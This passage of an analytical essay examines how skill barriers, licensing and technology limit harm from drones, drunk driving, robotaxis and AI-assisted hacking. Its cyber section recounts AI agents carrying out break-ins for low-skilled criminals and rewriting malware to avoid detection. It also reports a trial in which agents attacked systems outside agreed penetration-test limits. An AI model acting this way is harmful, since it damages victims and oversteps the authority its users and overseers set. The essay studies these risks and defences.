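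The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, according to *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. Magill (2026) reported in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* that there were 601 between April and June 2026, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. Drone flying is seasonal, though, and the same months of 2025 had 617. There were 304 reports in the last quarter of 2025, down from 382 in the same quarter of 2019. But Germany's 15 international airports recorded 166 sightings in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier, and Berlin's airport had to interrupt flights seven times, according to *Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026).

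Many of these reports may be mistaken. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot approaching New York reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. The FAA found no evidence of a drone that a United crew had reported near Newark three days earlier. Unconfirmed sightings can still disrupt flights. Controllers at Reagan National Airport in Washington briefly paused flights in September 2026 after two crews reported a drone, according to ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026).

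Confirmed collisions with crewed aircraft are much rarer. On 9 January 2025 Peter Akemann, a computer game developer with a doctorate in mathematics, launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades wildfire. The FAA had banned drones from the area. Akemann flew at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the drone, which hit a Canadian firefighting plane with two crew on board. The collision left a hole of about three by six inches in the wing, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*. The plane landed safely but could not fight the fires for four or five days.

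To find Akemann, FBI agents went from house to house collecting security-camera footage, as DroneXL (2025) reported, and later searched his home. He did not admit that the drone was his until after the search, a prosecutor told the court. His lawyer replied that Akemann had not known his drone struck the plane, because he had lost sight of the drone and assumed it had run out of power or hit a tree. In their announcement, prosecutors did not explain what had led agents to him or mention any identity signal from the drone.

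Akemann pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison to deter others and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). AIN (2025) reported that officials detected about four dozen private drones over the Los Angeles fires in the first week and that police made at least three arrests.

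Akemann was curious and careless, as most people who fly drones in prohibited places seem to be. Federal officials seized more than 50 drones near World Cup events in June 2026, and DroneLife found little sign of sophisticated attacks among them. Some operators do mean harm or commit crimes. Smugglers use drones to deliver contraband to prisons, and a court recently sent one smuggler to prison, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Drone Contraband Delivery at South Carolina Prison Leads to Federal Sentence* (2026). In July 2020 somebody flew a modified drone towards an electrical substation in Pennsylvania, but crashed it before it reached its target, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Adapting a drone for an attack still takes some skill that the ordinary buyer doesn't need.

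### Registration and tests

Since 2015 the FAA has required most hobbyists to register, apart from a few months in 2017 after a court struck the rule down. Registration costs $5, takes a few minutes and involves no test of skill or character. Its main purpose is to let police trace an owner. Authorised officers can enter a drone's serial or registration number into the FAA's lookup service and get the owner's details, but only if the owner registered, and people who plan to break the law have an obvious reason not to. Hobbyists also do not have to register drones under 250 grams, and DJI designed its popular Mini 4 Pro to weigh just under that.

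Hobbyists must also pass TRUST, a free online safety test. It covers the basic rules that a club would have taught, but nobody can really fail it, because candidates can correct wrong answers before they receive the certificate. By November 2025 the test's providers had issued more than 1.2 million certificates, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. That is far more people than the old clubs ever taught. It is unknown whether the test makes them fly more safely. Comparing them with people who skipped it would not settle the question, because careful people are more likely to take it.

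The rules for commercial operators are stricter. They must be at least 16, pass a 60-question exam on subjects such as airspace and weather, and undergo security vetting by the TSA. The exam has no practical part. About 482,000 people held the certificate in November 2025. The FAA can suspend or revoke it, so holders have something to lose. The agency suspended one operator's certificate after the drone became entangled with a paraglider and forced an emergency landing, and revoked another's for a flight in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home in Florida. But this threat works only on people who have a certificate. A Maryland man who flew an unregistered drone over a packed football stadium had none, though he told the Justice Department that he knew about the flight ban.

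### Remote ID

Since 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that drones requiring registration must broadcast a signal called Remote ID. The signal includes an identifying number, the drone's position and height, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. A police officer with a receiver can therefore find the operator during the flight. This could restore some of the observation that clubs provided, though the observers are strangers and may be miles away.

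In April 2025, a year after enforcement began, only half of commercial drone registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities. Receivers have a range of about ten miles at most, and no national network connects them. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so the operator has often packed up before anyone can arrive.

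The signal has been more useful to researchers than to police officers who need to act quickly. FAA maps divide the airspace around airports into squares, each with a maximum height for automatic approval. In ASSURE's 2025 data, which Unmanned Airspace summarised, 58 percent of drone operations were above the limit for their square. Some of these operators may have had special permission, so the figure does not show that most broke the law. It may also understate the problem, because the sensors cannot detect drones that broadcast nothing, and those probably include many of the worst offenders. But only about 5 percent of operations were above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly.

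### Geofencing and its removal

Geofencing is software that compares a drone's satellite position with a map and stops it from taking off in or entering a forbidden area. No US law required it, but DJI built it into its drones. Because DJI makes more than 96 percent of the drones that ASSURE detected, one company's decision covered almost the whole American fleet. Of all the replacements, geofencing came closest to the old skill barrier, because it stopped people who had never heard of the rules, even with no police officer nearby.

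DJI's geofencing was not reliable, however. Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on it and it had failed, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025). Determined users could also defeat similar limits. A man who photographed Vandenberg Space Force Base in California admitted installing software to override his drone's altitude restrictions, according to AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. Security forces still tracked the flight and found him with the drone in a nearby park.

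A few days after the Los Angeles collision, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that the operator can dismiss. It argued that operators should be responsible for their own flights, and that the authorities now had Remote ID to enforce the rules. ASSURE's researchers feared this would lead to more flights into protected airspace. The FAA's airport figures show no surge since the change, but they are too unreliable to show that it was harmless. A dismissible warning should still help operators who make an honest mistake, but it does not stop those who decide to ignore it.

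### Bringing drones down

By 2026 the authorities were relying more on detecting drones and forcing them down. When wildfires broke out near Spokane, Washington, that summer, an FBI team detected 41 unauthorised drones, according to *FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* (2026). Drones had already grounded firefighting aircraft, and the FBI used electronic countermeasures to bring some down, according to Police1's *If you see a drone, call 911* (2026). This method works even when operators never registered, took no test and switched off their signal. But it protects only places where a team is present, and the team usually arrives after the first drones have done damage.

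## Driving: licences, age limits, drink and robotaxis

Flying an aircraft takes enough skill to keep most people out, but most adults can learn to drive a car within a few months. The difficulty of driving has therefore never screened out many people, and governments use the licence for several purposes besides testing skill.

Licensing bars children from driving by setting a minimum age. It also lets the authorities check for poor eyesight and illness. In Britain, people with epilepsy must usually go a year without a seizure before they may drive. Courts can take licences away from people who drive drunk or dangerously. But these legal barriers don't physically prevent driving, since an ordinary car starts for anyone who has the key, including someone whose licence is suspended.

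### Driving lessons and crashes

If skill were the main protection, teaching people to drive should prevent crashes. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, looked for trials that had assigned young people at random to a driving course or to no course. They found three, all from the early 1980s:

| Trial | Participants | Crashed, with course | Crashed, without course |
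|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| Australia | 779 | 42% | 42% |
| New Zealand | 848 | 16% | 14.5% |

The trials followed people for different lengths of time, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Chance could explain all of the differences. But the DeKalb trial was large enough to show that the courses probably did not cut the share of students who crashed by more than about 2 percent.

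One reason is that the courses got teenagers onto the road sooner. Boys in the New Zealand trial who took the course got a licence after 111 days on average, compared with 300 days for the others, and the gap was wider among girls. In DeKalb County, 87 percent of the students who took a course got a licence, compared with 84.3 percent of the rest. If everyone who crashed had a licence, 31.5 percent of the licensed drivers who had taken a course crashed, compared with 31.7 percent of those who hadn't. The courses had not made students worse drivers, but slightly more of them had licences. Roberts and Kwan estimated that if a British schools programme raised the share of teenagers with a licence by 2 percent, another 27 might die or be seriously injured each year.

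Lessons for licensed drivers do no better. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes a review of 24 randomised trials of such lessons, which found no reduction in crashes.

Training may still help for a short time. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) cites a re-analysis of the DeKalb data that found 13.1 percent fewer crashes in the first six months after licensing. New drivers are most likely to crash in their first two or three months, so the effect could matter even if it later disappears. The DeKalb trial did not record how far the students drove, and cars and courses have changed a lot since. In Ohio, drivers under 18 must take professional lessons, and they crash less in their first months than people who get a licence at 18 without lessons, though people who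 wait until 18 may differ in other ways.

Walshe and colleagues are running a trial in Pennsylvania with about 1,000 learner drivers. Some get six hours of lessons with an instructor, others get two hours of online training in spotting hazards, and the rest take an online course about car maintenance and seat belts. The researchers expect to finish collecting data in December 2027. They will measure risk mainly by how often drivers brake hard, which a phone app can record, because a group of this size would probably have too few crashes to compare. They predict that the online hazard training will do more for safety, while the instructor's lessons will do more to help people pass the state driving test. If they are right, the test mostly measures skills other than those that keep new drivers safe.

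### Licences in stages

The evidence for graduated licensing is better. Teenagers first drive only under supervision, then on a licence that typically forbids driving late at night or with several young passengers, and later on a full licence. Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies, mostly from the United States. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5 percent in the first year, and crashes causing injury fell by a median of 21 percent. Each median comes from only five studies, and the falls in injury crashes ranged from 2 to 46 percent.

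The studies compared crash rates before and after a new law, or between places with and without one. None used random assignment, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But crash rates fell in every place studied, and stricter programmes seemed to reduce deaths more.

These programmes seem to work mainly by reducing how much teenagers drive. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, which describes a trial of a programme for parents and teenagers, attributes the benefit mostly to later licensing and fewer opportunities to crash. The crash rates are per head of population, so a 16-year-old who does not drive lowers them as much as one who drives carefully. Driving less is a hardship for a teenager with an evening job and no bus. The Cochrane review could not determine which restrictions matter most, so some may cause that hardship for little benefit.

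### Drunk drivers and hands-free systems

Driving by hand requires a person to be fit at the time, but this protects the public much less than it does with computer viruses, because a drunk can usually get a car moving and then make mistakes that kill people. A drunk's errors in writing a virus usually harm nobody. In 2023, about 12,400 people died in American crashes involving a drunk driver, roughly three in ten of all road deaths in the country.

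Driver assistance makes it easier to drive in that state. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, steers, accelerates and brakes on certain highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and remains responsible for the car. IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising such systems wears down attention and that many drivers trust them too much.

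On the night of 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit a stationary car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mustang was travelling at 72 mph in a construction zone with a 45 mph limit. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the crash killed two young men who were on the road after an earlier collision. The NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, found that the driver had failed to react because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also criticised Ford, whose system had allowed the car to go 27 mph over the limit.

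BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes. In this case it recorded them as on the road, although a photo from two seconds before impact appears to show a phone held above the wheel, according to Particle News. Police charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Even a perfect eye tracker would not have shown that the driver was drunk, because drunk people can look straight ahead. In another fatal BlueCruise crash, eight days earlier in San Antonio, the system detected that the driver was looking at the centre screen and gave two alerts, but the driver did not brake.

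At a hearing in March 2026, NTSB members said they were worried that impaired drivers seem to believe assistance will help them drive. A single crash cannot show how common that belief is, and the Philadelphia driver might have driven drunk in any car. Assistance may even prevent some crashes by keeping a drunk driver in lane. But someone who keeps drifting across the line may realise that they are unfit to drive, and police often spot drunk drivers by their weaving. Automated steering removes both warnings, while the driver still has to notice a stopped car ahead. The NTSB recommended better driver monitoring and stronger federal standards for these systems.

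### Cars that detect a drunk driver

A car could also check whether the driver is fit to drive. Courts already order many convicted drunk drivers to install a device that keeps the engine from starting until they pass a breath test. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require technology in all new cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. It must work without the driver having to do anything.

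The agency missed its 2024 deadline. NHTSA (2024) told Congress that it was still working through more than 18,000 public comments and reviewing whether alcohol detection was ready. CBT News, a car trade publication, reports that no product on the market yet meets the requirement for passive detection. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against defunding the rule (Hoodline, 2026), but opponents still object to surveillance and to cars that might not move in an emergency.

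Carmakers worry that drunk-driving detectors will stop sober drivers. Their trade association told regulators that even if the technology wrongly stopped only 1 trip in 10,000, thousands of sober drivers could have trouble every day (Carrier Management, 2026). An invented example shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose 2,000 of every million trips have a drunk driver and the detector catches 90 percent of them. It then stops 1,800 drunk drivers and, at the carmakers' error rate, about 100 sober ones. If it were wrong about 1 sober driver in 100, it would stop nearly 10,000 sober drivers, more than five for every drunk driver it stopped.

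At the lower error rate, almost everyone the car stopped would deserve it. The carmakers' objection would still have some force, because one of the hundred might be driving a child to hospital, and it would be strange to require a device that strands people without a way to appeal. Such errors would do less harm if the car limited its speed instead of refusing to start.

Even supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have two or three years to install the technology. The rule would apply only to new cars. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so most drunk drivers could avoid it for years.

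### Passengers who need no licence

A robotaxi passenger who is drunk, blind or fifteen years old is no more dangerous to other road users than any other passenger, because the car does the driving. Waymo, the best-known operator, gives more than half a million rides a week. Its cars drive without human supervision within certain areas, although remote staff can help when a car has trouble. Passengers can choose the destination and ask the car to pull over, but they cannot make it speed or drive into a crowd.

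Delegation is safer than assistance here, even though it removes more of the skill barrier, because the company, not the passenger, decides how the car drives. Robotaxis reduce drunk driving only if some of their drunk passengers would otherwise have driven home and would not have taken an ordinary taxi.

Robotaxi passengers don't drive, but age limits have survived for a different reason, which is concern about what might happen to a child alone in a car. In July 2025 Waymo opened accounts to 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix, linked to a parent's account, so that they could ride alone. At the time, California did not allow driverless services to carry minors without an adult.

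A human driver can be a danger to a child, which is why California requires background checks for drivers at services that specialise in carrying children. A robotaxi removes that danger, but it also removes someone who might notice that a teenager is frightened or that a drunk passenger has stopped responding. Waymo has cameras in its cars and support staff who can speak to passengers, though staff who look after many cars will probably miss some things a driver would notice.

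### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo's cars have been in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, in Fortune). Waymo made the comparison, using crash reports that it must file with the government. Over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 3.77 per million miles, which would mean more than 1,000 crashes over the same distance.

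The human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot produce a reliable rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also raised the human rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes thought to go unreported to the police. Removing that adjustment, and then a quarter of the remaining crashes on the assumption that alcohol caused them, would lower the human rate to about 1.9 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be 65 percent lower, so sobriety is unlikely to explain most of its advantage, though it may explain some.

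An independent IIHS study found something similar. It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The 68 percent figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

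Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect how its current cars perform. The figures for human drivers come only from surface streets, so the comparison is a poor guide to safety on freeways. The results also apply only to Waymo. Other operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, so neither regulators nor the public can calculate their crash rates.

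### Who is responsible when nobody is driving

A drunk driver who kills someone can lose their licence and go to prison. When software drives, somebody else has to be accountable. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that is the company that obtains authorisation for the self-driving car. The company must keep the car driving safely and legally, and the government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Giving regulators false or incomplete safety information is a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable for it.

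Under the act, the duties of the people inside depend on whether one of them may have to take over the driving. If so, that person must be fit and qualified to drive, but is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If not, everyone on board is a passenger, and a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. The act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the average in Waymo's comparison, because careful and competent people do not drive drunk. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

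In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice carries no fine of its own. It is useful mainly because the DMV issues the permits that a driverless service needs and can restrict them.

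On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. But its cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the DMV told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The order covers passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

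Such an order is much more powerful than suspending one person's licence. It took a whole fleet off the freeways before anyone was hurt. A suspended driver can often keep driving unnoticed, but Waymo could hardly do the same with a fleet. Waymo also has the money to pay for harm it causes, whereas many drunk drivers are *judgment-proof*, meaning they cannot pay and so have little to fear from a lawsuit. But regulators need more power over a fleet than over a single driver, because the fleet's cars run the same software and can all make the same mistake.

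Waymo cannot return to California's freeways until it shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo has also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California's order did not require it to.

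## Breaking into computers

Computer crime was mainly limited by the skill it required. The skill needed fell sharply in the 1990s, when skilled programmers began to publish tools that attacked known flaws automatically. Unskilled attackers known as script kiddies, many of them teenagers, downloaded and ran these tools. In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from the Montreal area, used ready-made programs to flood Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN with traffic until their websites stopped responding. He boasted about it in chat rooms, which helped the police find him.

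Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that script kiddies still needed a more skilled programmer to write the code before they could exploit even a publicly known flaw. An AI agent, which runs programs and acts on the results by itself, can write that code on request.

### What the attackers could do themselves

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls are devices that control traffic between a network and the internet. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that the attacker was probably one person or a small group after money. The attacker tried common passwords on management pages that owners had left open to the internet without a second login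 step. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords, which opened some of the networks behind them. In several organisations the attacker copied the credentials of every account, and also went after backup servers, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. AI services wrote the plans and enough software to normally suggest a well-funded team of developers. The attacker could run standard tools but could not repair an attack that failed, or improvise when a network differed from the plan. Against well-maintained systems, the attacker mostly gave up and moved on. AWS knows this from the attacker's notes, which were stored unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. In them, the attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected".

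In a June 2026 case, the attacker did even less of the work. He ran AI coding agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to security researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions and break-ins at 14 or more companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he often typed instructions as vague as "recon this", and the agent found exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. The agent also estimated what the data was worth, but the logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

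He then gave himself away by asking the agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking attacker delegated almost the entire job of breaking into websites to AI agents, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the attacker had left the agents' control software exposed to the internet. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, the agents started on 25 September and had tried more than 1,200 websites by mid-October. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. A successful break-in typically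 took about 23 hours. At that rate, 100 break-ins would take one person 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The AI bill for the whole campaign was about $5,000.

Nobody has established how skilled this attacker was. The instructions outlined preferred tactics, which a complete beginner might not have had. The agents were resourceful. When they found no weakness in one big company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to make it run their commands. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said. Reuters could not determine how much data the attacker took, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that its breached site held only product support information.

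Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers the company caught using its models, and states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." One was a French-speaking activist, working alone, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. He or she got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including some that showed people's political opinions. But others in the report had technical training. Two members of a Chinese group that targeted about 50 organisations were studying computing at university. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another.

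Skilled attackers also do some of the work by hand. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent searched for targets and started attacks without supervision. The confirmed damage came from the attacks the human carried out manually.

### Teenagers in Japan

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three pupils aged 14 to 16 who had met through online games. Police suspect them of buying more than three billion user names and passwords from a contact on the messaging app Telegram, breaking into accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and signing up for new lines. They allegedly resold the lines for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million, roughly $50,000, according to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children*. One told investigators they had picked Rakuten for its lax identity checks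 and wanted attention for "a sophisticated crime".

The pupils had written a program to enter the passwords and fill in the forms, and used ChatGPT to work more efficiently. They probably already knew how to program, so ChatGPT would have helped them with the work rather than done it for them. Another teenager then got hold of their program and used it for his own break-in, which made him a script kiddie in the old sense.

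In another Japanese case, a high school pupil from Osaka allegedly took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, in January 2025. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he used a program he had made with ChatGPT's help. People often describe the case as one in which ChatGPT turned a novice into a hacker.

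In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, aged 18, who denies part of the allegations. He had taught himself programming from the age of about eight and once came third in a security competition, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. It is unclear how well the first boy could program without ChatGPT, but at least one of the suspects was not a novice. The program had circulated in a group chat, and investigators believe a boy who was in sixth grade at the time, aged 11 or 12, may also have taken part.

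### Measuring how much AI helps novices

The cases cannot show what the attackers would have managed without AI. The best evidence on that question is a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half the participants could use leading chatbots of 2025.

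Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. But the differences in completion were generally small enough to be due to chance. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, the effort required filters out fewer people, because AI helps beginners through the stage where many give up.

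The trial's results were out of date almost as soon as it ended. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents available to the public in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that needed no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install such an agent could do the same, although they did not test this on novices. The challenges also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond.

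In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between August 2025, when the trial's newest models came out, and April 2026. An attacker can also pay for better results from the same model. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, letting an agent process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the operator.

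Other studies suggest that beginners benefit but do not become experts. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple attacks, and those who received AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. In a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 73 percent of the teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the others. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that weaker teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than similar teams without it, often because the AI kept repeating a failed approach. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

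Skill at using AI may partly replace skill at hacking. In another contest, people who knew a lot about AI but little about security scored competitively, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). People with moderate security skills who were new to AI solved few challenges. The need for AI skill is still a barrier, but a low one, because far more people practise using AI than breaking into networks.

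Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. They paired 40 people by similar experience and gave an AI agent to one person in each pair, chosen at random. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same test network, and experts scored each weakness the participants found for severity.

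| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | The AI agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Attacked systems outside the agreed limits | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |
| Attempts outside the agreed limits | 8 | 505 | 73 |

Everyone got into the outer part of the network, including the agent working alone. Getting from there to the inside was the hardest step, and people with AI managed it far more often than people without it. Those who got inside found weaknesses on about eight systems each, with or without AI. The agent alone found plenty of weaknesses but never got inside, so human judgement still made a difference. That may not last, since the agent ran on a fairly cheap model.

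### Effort, norms and helpers

The man in the OALABS logs did not need years of study to attack companies, so the effort of learning to hack did little to stop him. Criminals also have less need for helpers, since AI agents can do work that they once had to recruit programmers to do. But attackers still rely on suppliers. The Rakuten pupils bought their passwords, and the man in the OALABS logs used AI agents he had stolen.

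Schneier's argument that long learning instils a moral code fits hacking less well than medicine, because many hackers teach themselves, without teachers or patients. Some become skilled without acquiring such a code, and in those cases there is no such safeguard for AI to remove. For example, the competition entrant in the Kaikatsu case had been programming for years, and one of the Chinese students was applying for security jobs while taking part in illegal break-ins.

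Penetration testers have one strong norm, which is to attack only the systems the client has agreed to. Yu and colleagues found that most people with AI broke this norm, while most people without AI followed it. Four participants made 87 percent of the attempts to go outside the agreed limits, but even excluding them and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI did so, compared with 2 of 16 without. A tester working by hand can stop before attacking each target because they have to choose it themselves. An agent may choose the next target while its user is not paying attention, so even a user who has absorbed the norm may break it.

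Some of the old protections still worked. The attacker in the firewall campaign failed against patched systems, and the three 2026 campaigns described earlier came to light because the attackers were careless. A more experienced criminal would probably have encrypted the notes and not kept a CV with the tools. Using AI also creates new evidence. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Talos, the security team of the network company Cisco, draws on a large collection of AI prompt logs that attackers left behind. With such logs, other people can again see some of what attackers do, although usually after the damage is done.

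Researchers could describe these campaigns in detail because the attackers were careless, so the campaigns don't show that AI-assisted attackers usually expose themselves. A careful beginner with the same agents might never appear in a report, and some attackers may even ask an AI system how to cover their tracks.

### Scale and neglected defences

Perhaps skill was never the main limit. The firewalls had weak passwords, which people could guess long before AI, and AI mostly let the attacker try far more of them. Murray and colleagues' risk models also did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. The security company Sophos argues in *When the attacker is an AI agent* that it makes surprisingly little difference to a defender whether a human or an AI is attacking. It describes a "loud" AI attack that existing detection systems caught. On this view, AI makes attacks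 faster and more numerous, and the remedy is the security work that organisations should have done anyway.

But attacking at scale used to require skill. It took several competent people to find exposed devices all over the world, sort the files stolen from them and attack the networks behind them. A low success rate is also tolerable when each attempt takes little effort. The agents in the October campaign got into roughly one site in twelve. At that rate, somebody with time to attack only a dozen sites a year by hand would expect about one success.

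Organisations could also get away with poor defences partly because few people had the time to look for weaknesses. That lack of time is a latent constraint in Surden's sense, like the tedium that once protected court files. Agents remove it because they can search all night for little money. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that a successful break-in in the October campaign cost about $50, and that Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Fortune that such prices change "the economics of exploitation".

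The objection also weakens as models improve. The attacker in the firewall campaign could not get past patched systems in early 2026, but the agents in October found a way in even though the obvious routes were closed. The targets were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an attacker's lack of skill protects well-run organisations less than it did.

The disagreement affects which safeguards are worth having. If AI mainly lets competent criminals attack more targets, keeping novices away from the strongest models will prevent relatively little harm, though fixing weak passwords will still help.

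### Defending the targets

Every attacker has to get past the target's own defences, whichever AI model the attacker uses. AWS recommends keeping management pages off the open internet, installing updates and requiring a second login step. The second step alone would probably have stopped most of the firewall break-ins. Rakuten let customers open up to 15 lines on one account without asking for identity documents for the extra ones. Requiring those documents would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

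None of this advice is new, but many organisations still do not follow it. One reason is that customers suffer part of the harm when a company loses their data. Manufacturers could achieve more than warnings can by selling firewalls that require more than a password to log in from the internet. As with DJI's geofencing, one company's decision would then protect many users who had never thought about the problem.

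Detection is harder to rely on because security products often recognise malicious software by features of known malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its software, and rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Watching for unusual behaviour, such as an account that suddenly copies every password in the network, should be more reliable because rewriting the software does not change what the attacker is trying to do.

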